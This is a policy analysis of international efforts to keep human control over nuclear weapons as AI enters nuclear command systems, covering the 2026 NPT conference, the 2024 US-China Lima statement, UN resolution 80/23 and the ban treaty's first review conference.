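The review conferences are the treaty's main forum for new problems, and states had been raising AI in the review process for some time. In a working paper for the 2022 conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Fourteen non-nuclear states, among them Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan and Sweden, submitted the Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025) to a preparatory meeting. In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) called the discussion up to then vague and expected resistance once it turned to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

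The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft of the outcome on 6 May. The draft called for "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" and for measures against risks such as interference in command and control. Many states supported this language, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several said the draft did too little about AI in NC3, and several wanted it to explicitly mention decisions on nuclear use.

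*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) as supporters of some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that nobody may delegate a decision to use nuclear weapons to an automated system. South Korea's support is notable because it relies on US nuclear weapons for protection.

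The next draft, on 13 May, mentioned AI by name but covered less. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unofficial and unverified comparison of the texts, quotes the new wording as "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". Its quotations match the fragments that other observers published. Like the 2024 joint statement by the American and Chinese presidents, this version covers only the decision itself. The three Western powers' 2022 promise was broader, covering actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. So the revision may have met the request to mention decisions on use while leaving out the steps before them.

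The draft of 17 May kept the narrower scope. According to the comparison of that revision, also titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, it dropped the reference to interference in command and control and added one to the benefits of new technology. Elbahtimy (2026) reported in *One Day To Go* that on 21 May the text no longer mentioned human control. All that remained was a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of voluntary measures. The final draft of 22 May kept that phrase.

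According to Sethi and Samudra, Russia objected to the human-control language as unnecessary, and a commentary at InDepthNews describes Russia as the only opponent. The United Nations account of the closing session confirms the deletion but not who asked for it. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The evidence supports this better for Russia than for the other four nuclear-weapon states, which had all published some commitment to human control. But none of the five had backed resolution 80/23, and the other four may not have minded leaving the objection to Russia.

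The conference adopted nothing on AI or any other substantive matter. Viet decided not to put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it and Iran refused it. According to the United Nations catalogue, the official final document therefore consists of a report on the conference's organisation, a list of its papers, and summary records with a list of participants.

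MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes that review conferences decide by consensus. In 2026, states that wanted a rule on human control dropped it to make agreement easier, but the conference still failed to reach agreement because of Iran. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. A proposal on AI in this forum can therefore be blocked by its opponents or by an unrelated dispute among the 191 parties.

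However, a state that objects does not always get its way under consensus. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States tried to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests from the 2026 draft, but most other states kept it in. Earlier review conferences had endorsed the test ban by consensus, so the United States was asking the other states to retreat from an agreed position. Those conferences had not endorsed human control. Getting a first sentence into an agreed text is probably the hardest step, and states could then defend it at later conferences.

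The decision rule explains only part of the difference between 1968 and 2026. Under majority voting in 1968, India could not block the treaty, whereas in 2026 Russia could apparently remove a paragraph. But both superpowers also wanted a text in 1968, and majority voting would have achieved much less if either had not.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and possible to weigh. IAEA inspectors treat a plant's material rather like a bank balance:

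*missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 30 and ships 25, it should have 105. If inspectors find only 104.6, the missing 0.4 kilograms is well below the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement errors at the largest plants can exceed 8 kilograms over a year, but cameras and seals help compensate for them.

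Software has no such balance, because copying a model leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. An inspector who approves a warning program cannot know that the same version is running the next day. Even with the code, the inspector might not be able to tell how a large model would behave in an unprecedented crisis. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but a program that classifies radar signals may need very few of them.

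A rule on AI in NC3 would also require inspections in places the NPT never opened to inspectors. The treaty requires inspection only of peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Britain offered in 1967 to admit inspectors to their civilian plants, but no nuclear-weapon state has let the IAEA examine its command posts. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable considered which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspection looks like the hardest part of the NPT to apply to AI.

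The politics are different too. In the 1960s the superpowers wanted other countries to give something up, and offered technology, a promise to negotiate and regular reviews in return. With AI in NC3, the nuclear-armed states would be giving something up. Mexico and Sweden have no comparable restraint to offer them, so non-nuclear states mostly lack the leverage that produced Articles IV to VII (a later section models this kind of bargaining). They can still offer or withhold cooperation on other matters, but that is a weaker position than West Germany had in 1967.

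Reporting would transfer to military AI more easily than inspection would. The 2026 drafts proposed that each of the five nuclear-weapon states present a national report at review conferences. Under the 21 May version, the UN would have circulated other states' questions in advance. Delegates could have asked which warning tasks a government gives to software, and what its officers check before they act on a result. They could not have verified the answers, but a government that had publicly described its procedures might find it awkward to abandon them. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would not have had to answer.

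## The 2024 United States–China statement: nuclear powers setting their own rule

On 16 November 2024, eighteen months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference dropped its language on human control, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence about it between themselves. They met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific economic summit and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

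### One sentence from Lima

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the presidents did not sign a joint document. In both accounts, the nuclear sentence appears among passages on drugs, trade and Taiwan. The American sentence does not mention AI, though the sentences around it do. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, is more explicit and refers to "human control, instead of AI". China's first readout, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, omitted a line about developing military AI prudently. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), later included that line, so the two governments' texts nearly match.

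The statement came a year after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed to work together on AI risk. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That September, China declined to endorse the Seoul military AI summit's text, which called for human control in nuclear decisions. After the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how China's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for China and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

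China accepted in a bilateral meeting something close to what it had refused at Seoul, where dozens of states took part. This is some evidence that small groups reach agreement more easily, but the comparison is imperfect because the Seoul wording also covered the actions that inform a decision. China may have objected to the forum, the wider scope, or both.

Sullivan made only modest claims for the agreement. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere". Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said he had no assurances.

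Neither government defined human control or said where a decision begins. Suppose a program reports an incoming attack with 98 per cent confidence, ranks three responses and recommends the first. A president who approves it a minute later has literally made the decision but has added very little to it. The statement also does not cover the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and it sets up no inspections, reports or review meetings. Other governments had no part in it and were not invited to join.

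### The broader promise of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already gone further in a working paper for the 2022 NPT conference, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy and included it in a list of measures that the conference could endorse. The paper never mentions AI, so the promise applies to any kind of automation.

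The two wordings give different answers for several possible uses of AI:

| Use of AI | 2024 statement by the United States and China | 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Software tells the president that an attack is under way, and no officer has checked | Compatible | In conflict, if the assessment counts as "critical" |
| A model drafts strike options and officers review them | Compatible | Compatible |
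| A model decides to launch | In conflict | In conflict |
| The president orders a strike and software fires the missiles without a crew | Compatible | In conflict, if firing counts as "critical" |
| The president has one minute to approve what the software recommends | Compatible on a literal reading | Hard to square with a separate promise of "sufficient time" |

The last row draws on another item in the 2022 paper, in which the three governments committed to keeping procedures that give leaders time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. The Lima sentence has no equivalent. The wording on control also differs, since the three governments wrote that they "will maintain" it, while Biden and Xi affirmed a need to maintain it.

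The word "critical" leaves a gap in the 2022 wording too. A government could decide that software which sorts radar signals is merely helpful and that only the final briefing is critical, then keep officers at the briefing and remove them from every earlier step. But opponents could at least dispute its reading of the phrase.

The three allies, whose policies were already close, produced a broader text than the two rivals, the United States and China. The parties' aims seem to have mattered more here than their number.

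### What the nine states have said

In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Russia and India have since made statements on the subject. The table relies mainly on the Arms Control Association's July 2026 review, which has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Public position on human control | What it covers |
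|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) | Warning and advice, decision, execution |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, plus the three-power promise (2022) | As above |
| France | Its report to the 2026 NPT conference recalls the three-power promise | As above |
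| China | The Lima sentence (2024); people must bear "ultimate responsibility" and control all relevant weapons systems (2025) | The decision on use, and weapons systems in general terms |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by top leaders (2026) | Nuclear weapons in general; no specific steps |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) | The decision |
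| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use; also endorsed the Seoul text (2024) | The decision, and through the Seoul text the steps around it |
| Israel | None known | – |
| North Korea | None known | – |

The American position has survived a change of president, which Sullivan could not promise. The Trump administration changed the wording slightly, leaving out the 2022 reference to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. Read strictly, the new version would require only one officer somewhere in the warning process, though the drafters may just have been shortening a long sentence.

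The commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied. This objection would disappear if the technology improved. Russia also opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. This may explain why it described its own policy of human judgement in a national report to the 2026 conference but, by most accounts, resisted a shared sentence on human control at the same meeting. Russia can revise a national report on its own, but it would need other governments' consent to revise a shared text.

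Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a promise about how it decides to use them. North Korea's silence is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law leaves open whether people or machines would carry out the strike, and it could mean that officers have been ordered in advance to fire. No other government has published anything so close to the opposite of the Lima sentence on human control.

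### Why the owners might meet alone

The case for limiting talks to nuclear-armed states rests partly on who operates the systems and partly on secrecy, both discussed earlier. Lima adds an argument about speed. A president can immediately order that two officers must confirm any warning classified by software, without approval from a parliament or a treaty conference. If the nuclear-armed states agree on such a step in private, they can all take it within weeks.

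Private talks could also cover details that no government would discuss in front of 190 others. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify together which features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states could then work out how each feature might cause problems in different parts of nuclear command. The researchers cite past cooperation on permissive action links as a precedent. These devices stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. A nuclear-armed state benefits when its rival installs them, because it would be the target of the rival's unauthorised launch. The United States and China are likewise each safer if the other's warning software works, so each has a selfish reason to help the other avoid mistakes.

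Russia opposed General Assembly resolution 80/23 on the grounds that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first, as Mennesson and Harjani report. The United States also opposed a UN role in AI and nuclear issues in October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* (2026). In their 2022 paper, however, France, Britain and the United States wrote that progress towards disarmament would need "a broad coalition" of states, international organisations, businesses and campaign groups.

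Deciding which nuclear powers should meet is more awkward. Two met in Lima, and a meeting of the five recognized by the NPT would leave out India and Pakistan. A meeting of all nine would have to include North Korea, which has built its arsenal in defiance of the UN Security Council. Israel would also have to attend as a nuclear-armed state, and so admit that it has nuclear weapons.

### The record since Lima

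The nuclear-weapon states have had ample opportunity to talk privately since November 2024, but privacy alone does not seem to have been enough for them to make progress. The five have their own forum, the P5 process, and met in Casablanca in spring 2026, a few weeks before the NPT conference. *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, by Liang and Flatoff, reported no signs of progress. In July, twenty months after the Lima statement, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

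Contacts between the United States and China then increased. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a meeting in September 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had also met under Biden. After Xi visited Washington the same week, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

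An incident channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis. If an American program attacked Chinese networks by mistake, a quick explanation might stop China from treating the attack as the start of a war. But the announcement does not mention nuclear weapons, and a channel helps only if officials on the other end answer it and believe what they hear.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from a single television interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, which would let software start a minor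 operation alone.

Bessent's account is much broader than the Lima sentence because it applies to conventional forces, but it sets a weaker requirement, human involvement rather than human control. A human who presses a button on a machine's instruction is involved but may not be in control. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

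Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi at the same gathering, and the three issued a declaration. It promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but contains no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Still, the commitment to talk by the three countries with the largest arsenals is a real change from the spring. Dialogue might in time produce the detailed work that nuclear-armed states say only they can do.

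So far, though, no government has announced that it changed its NC3 because of the Lima statement. Some may have done so in secret, but the two governments presented human control as their existing practice, so there was probably little to change. The statement is therefore a poor test of the claim that nuclear-armed states change their practice only under rules they helped to write, because it did not require the two states that wrote it to do anything new.

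### A promise that costs little

Critics would say this is what to expect when nuclear powers write their own rules, since they give up only options they never wanted and keep the rest. Su and colleagues cite experts who think that commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks or a framework to govern them. Some officials from non-nuclear states worry instead that insisting on a human decision may make nuclear use seem acceptable as long as a human orders it.

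The complaint about cost can be made more precise. A promise is informative only if a government that meant to break it would be less likely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a certain government will keep people in charge of launches. Every government that will do so would make the promise, and so would nine in ten of those that won't. Once the government makes the promise, the observer's estimate should rise to:

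*0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91*

That is hardly any change. If inspections frightened off nine in ten of the governments that would break the promise, the same calculation would give about 0.99. The numbers are invented, but they show why a promise that nobody can check should reassure people so little, even when it is sincere.

Some governments have refused to make the promise, however, so making it must involve giving up a little. China turned down the Seoul text, and Russia apparently had a sentence that roughly described its own stated policy removed from the NPT draft. They may have feared that later drafters would stretch the wording, or wanted something in exchange for it.

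Verification is harder to fix. Nothing public suggests that even the United States and China can verify each other's promise, let alone that a third country such as Chile can verify both. The realistic aim for now is better information. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) recommends that nuclear-armed states say more about their fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that a weapon could be used by accident or without authority. It argues that they can do this without revealing secrets, citing France, which already discusses such safeguards in unclassified form. It also suggests that the five compare their practices in private. A published review could state which steps in a warning need a human and how officers train to disagree with a machine. Outsiders could not confirm this information, but they could notice if a state changed it or stopped publishing it.

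### Words that others can reuse

Defenders of the Lima statement can reply that a modest shared sentence is valuable because others can cite it later. In January 2022, the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Bugos and Masterson (2022) reported in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War*. The declaration did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine seven weeks later and making nuclear threats, but by July the three Western powers were citing it and calling on Russia to recommit to it.

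The sentences on human control have spread further. The phrase that France, Britain and the United States used in 2022 reappeared almost unchanged in the Seoul text, which is how Pakistan came to endorse it. The General Assembly took note of both statements in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and urged other governments to make similar ones. India and Russia then stated their positions within about six months. The timing proves little, since Russia was reporting to the NPT conference anyway, but it is what we would expect if the earlier statements had made it harder to stay silent.

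A drawback of reuse is that a narrow text can become the most that anyone will accept. The language in the 2026 NPT drafts had narrowed to roughly the scope of the Lima sentence before disappearing. There is no public evidence that anyone cited Lima to justify the narrowing. But a government that wanted to keep warning software out of the text could point to a formula that the American and Chinese presidents had both approved, and states that wanted broader language had no part in choosing that formula.

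## Resolution 80/23 and the ban-treaty conference: rules written by non-nuclear states

A year after the Lima meeting, governments without nuclear weapons wrote their own rule on the same subject. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, which covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risk of using AI in these systems. At a conference in December 2026, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution or attended the conference.

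### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025, its delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. All UN members debate disarmament in the First Committee before the full Assembly votes. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored the draft resolution with Mexico. All six belong to the ban treaty, and nuclear powers once tested bombs in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. Ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, became sponsors before the vote.

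In the preamble, the UN General Assembly expresses concern that AI could weaken human control, distort the picture that decision-makers see and leave them less time to respond. It is also concerned that malfunctions, security vulnerabilities, bias and hallucinations (false outputs that look plausible) in AI systems could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. The preamble takes note of the Lima sentence and of France and Britain's 2022 promise, but omits the American part in that promise. It also mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament.

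Four operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly asks for or decides something. The first "demands" human control and oversight over NC3 systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are gone. It covers every sensor and radio link, whereas the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and the three Western powers' promise covers only "critical" actions. But it does not define control or oversight. Because software already calculates missile tracks before any person sees them, several nuclear-armed states could be in breach under a strict reading and none under a lenient one.

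"Demands" also overstates the Assembly's powers. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can recommend measures on peace and security but cannot impose them on states. Its binding decisions mostly concern internal matters such as the budget.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm and implement human control and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform relevant forums about these measures, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have already made some public statement on human control. Few have explained how it works, for instance which warnings an officer must confirm, so outsiders would learn something new from those details. The paragraph uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)'s term "nuclear-weapon States",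 which on a strict reading excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves the work to existing forums, including meetings of treaty parties. The NPT review conference, an obvious place to start, opened five months later. As described earlier, it dropped its sentence on human control and then ended without an agreed text.

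Paragraph 4 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is the only paragraph with a direct effect, because the Assembly controls its own agenda. Mennesson and Harjani say that the resolution established "a key platform" for dialogue. That description seems generous, since Mexico had assured the committee that its text created no new mechanism or process. States gained an occasion to make statements and vote again.

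### Who voted for it

The committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The table groups the votes recorded in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). In the table, umbrella states are the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and Belarus, which relies on Russia's umbrella.

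| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states (9) | 0 | 6: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 3: China, India, Pakistan | 0 |
| Umbrella states (33) | 1: Australia | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Other states (151) | 114 | 2: Argentina, Burundi | 9 | 26 |
| All UN members (193) | 115 | 8 | 44 | 26 |

The full Assembly voted 118 to 9 on 1 December, again with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

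Of the states that voted in committee, 91 per cent of those outside any nuclear alliance were in favour, compared with 3 per cent of umbrella states. Reliance on an ally's nuclear weapons predicts the vote much better than concern about AI does. Earlier that year, Germany, Japan and Sweden had joined Kazakhstan in a paper urging NPT members to address emerging technologies, but they abstained on the resolution, which Kazakhstan sponsored. South Korea also abstained, although it had hosted the summit whose text called for human control in nuclear decisions.

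Still, no umbrella state joined the United States and Russia in voting against resolution 80/23. The same day, the Assembly also adopted a text calling on states to join the ban treaty, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. That text had almost the same number of supporters as resolution 80/23 but five times as many opponents. Japan, for example, had voted against the ban-treaty text in committee but abstained on Mexico's. Many American allies apparently found human control hard to oppose openly, even in a resolution they would not support.

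The committee also voted separately on the draft's preambular paragraph about the defects of AI (94 to 8, with 47 abstentions) and the paragraph that created the agenda item (101 to 7, with 43 abstentions). These votes reveal more about governments' reasons than the vote on the whole text does.

| State | Defects of AI | Agenda item | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Israel, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Against | Against |
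| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Belgium, Canada, Japan | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| Switzerland | Abstained | For | For |
| Australia | For | For | For |

### Why states that promise human control held back

France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a speech delivered on behalf of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, includes three sentences on the resolution. The three states objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their commitment to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

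The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions only benefits related to disarmament and risk reduction, and omits the possibility that AI might catch a false alarm or give a leader more time. But the complaint does not explain why Britain, France and the United States also voted against the paragraph on the agenda item, which makes no claim about AI. Japan shared their concern about balance, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript. It abstained on the text as a whole but voted to keep the subject on the agenda. The three governments seem to have objected to the General Assembly's handling the subject, as well as to the text's content.

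The United States had a more mundane reason to dislike new agenda items. It told the committee that sponsors should bring back their nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually, to avoid repeating the same contentious votes. That could explain an American vote against paragraph 4, though it fits France and Britain less well.

Russia was more open about wanting the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject first. Its delegate said those states should treat AI as one part of the wider nuclear balance. The delegate also called the resolution premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, and urged other delegations to vote against it.

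The point about definitions is a fair criticism of paragraph 1 but a weaker reason for having no rule. A government could promise, without defining AI, that two officers will confirm every warning. Russia has also described its own policy in undefined terms.

India took a middle position. It told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and accepted that AI in NC3 raises questions. But it thought the concepts needed more discussion, that AI might improve NC3, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. India's objections would be easier to meet than Russia's, because better definitions and a paragraph on benefits would answer most of them.

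China and Pakistan explained other votes to the committee the day before the vote but did not mention this resolution, so their reasons are harder to establish. China may have objected to the request to publish doctrine, even though the resolution quotes China's own sentence from Lima. In remarks about a Japanese draft, it opposed turning nuclear transparency into a uniform standard and wanted each country to decide voluntarily what to disclose. Pakistan voted for the paragraph on AI's defects, which suggests that it shares that concern. But it rejects the NPT as discriminatory, and may have disliked a text that refers to "nuclear-weapon States" and sends the work to meetings of treaty parties.

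The resolution's framing of disarmament probably also mattered to several of these governments. The preamble opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and each of the first three operative paragraphs applies "pending" that elimination. A state that relies on its own or an ally's nuclear weapons for defence may not want to endorse that framing just to support a sentence on AI.

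The other reason is that a vote against is an easy way to stop a demand from becoming customary law, which binds states through their general practice and their belief that the law requires it. In 1996, the International Court of Justice considered whether the Assembly's many resolutions against nuclear weapons had become customary law. The court accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of such a rule, but found that these had attracted too many negative votes and abstentions. Nuclear-armed states do think about the risk of resolutions becoming law. In the speech explaining their votes on AI, France, Britain and the United States denied that the ban treaty contributes to customary law in any way, and Israel and Pakistan made similar statements that week.

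### What Mexico's concessions bought

Majority voting let Mexico keep its broad first paragraph despite opposition from six nuclear-armed states. Russia voted no and lost by more than a hundred votes. Six months later, at the NPT conference, where the parties decide by consensus, Russia apparently had a much shorter sentence removed. The subject and most of the states were the same, so this is fairly good evidence that letting states block a text weakens it more than having many participants does.

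But Mexico also weakened its own draft, though no rule required it to. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text "had to give up on a considerable portion" of its ambition. It added that the nuclear-weapon states had turned their backs anyway, despite Mexico's efforts to find common ground. Even the title cautiously refers to "possible" risks, although Egypt and Zimbabwe both told the committee that the risks are real.

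The concessions did win some votes. Switzerland voted for the draft and credited Mexico with making it more focused and balanced. But it thought the paragraph on defects mixed general computer faults with problems specific to AI, and could be read as implying that an AI error leads directly to a nuclear incident. Switzerland also wanted a clearer account of what should happen next.

Winning over Australia mattered more, because it hosts a ground station for American early-warning satellites and so plays a part in US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It too wanted the resolution to say more about AI's opportunities, but it voted in favour partly because the text supported commitments that China, France, Britain and the United States had already made. It described the resolution as a "demand signal" for human control and for openness about nuclear doctrine. It also called the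 nuclear-weapon states integral to any future discussions and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to them.

So Mexico weakened its draft and gained a few votes from non-nuclear states, but none from nuclear-armed states. In hindsight, it might have done better to keep the stronger draft, since it had more votes than it needed. Mexico could reply that the next vote matters too, and that it might still win over India, which asked for more deliberation, and Japan, which offered to continue the dialogue with Mexico.

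### The ban treaty's first review conference

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes much further than resolution 80/23. It forbids its parties to make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The ban on help could affect NC3, because it arguably stops a party from hosting another country's warning radar. A conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with all nine nuclear-armed states absent. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

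The states that stayed away object to the procedure as well as the content. Pakistan complains that the treaty was negotiated outside the established disarmament bodies, and Israel objects to both the forum and its rules. India would rather negotiate disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. The non-nuclear states moved to a forum with voting because any member of the conference could block them, so states that insist on returning to it are in practice demanding a veto.

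The parties held their first review conference in New York in the week ending 4 December 2026. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, delegations came from the 75 parties, 26 signatories that had not ratified, and 46 observers, for a total of 147 states, or about three-quarters of the UN's members. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

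The parties adopted a declaration that deals briefly with AI. In it, they warn that using AI and other new technologies for command and early warning "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". Early warning is the stage that already relies most on software. They also ask nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control.

Most of the declaration is about nuclear weapons in general. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes a passage challenging "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and another promising dialogue with states outside the treaty. The two passages are in tension, because a government whose defence rests on deterrence is unlikely to sign a document that calls deterrence a fallacy, whatever it thinks about AI. Supporters of the ban have a reason to address AI and nuclear weapons in general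 together, given the worry already mentioned that insisting on human control may seem to condone nuclear use. Zimbabwe had expressed this worry explicitly a year earlier, when it told the First Committee that its vote for resolution 80/23 was not "a license for any use".

The parties were more cautious about measures they would have to pay for themselves. They agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for assistance and clean-up. The delay is understandable, since many of the parties are poor and some were harmed by other countries' tests. But it also fits the complaint that outsiders readily adopt duties for others.

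### Whether the owners take any notice

Critics say texts like these change nothing. The 114 states outside any nuclear alliance that voted for Mexico's draft have no nuclear command posts to put under human control, and the states that have them stayed away or refused their support. No government has announced a change to its NC3 because of the resolution. ORF calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

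Supporters usually reply that an Assembly resolution sets a public standard and makes nuclear-armed states explain themselves. There is decent evidence that it makes them explain themselves. In October 2025, researchers surveying official policy found no clear Indian position on AI and nuclear weapons. On 3 November, three days after the committee's vote, India told the committee that humans would decide on nuclear use, and it repeated the commitment in 2026. India may have held this view for years, but it put the policy on the record because it had to explain its abstention. This is the easiest to trace of the effects that supporters could claim for the resolution.

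The vote also prompted the Trump administration to join France and Britain in an October 2025 statement repeating the full wording of 2022. The looser American wording of 2026, described earlier, suggests that the statement did not commit the United States to those exact words.

However, governments cannot be forced to give reasons. Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution and still have no known position on human control.

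The resolution mostly took its public standard from nuclear powers. China, the United States, France and Britain had all affirmed human control before Mexico drafted the resolution. The non-nuclear states extended the standard to the whole of NC3 and added a request to publish how control works in practice. Nuclear-armed states have so far adopted neither addition. The first draft at the 2026 NPT conference called for human control "at all times", which is close in breadth to paragraph 1, but states had been raising AI in that forum for years and might have proposed the same words without the resolution.

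Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, claimed a different kind of influence for the ban treaty, saying the December conference had already affected nuclear powers. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its law on compensation for test victims that same week. Parke said both governments knew the issue was important to the conference.

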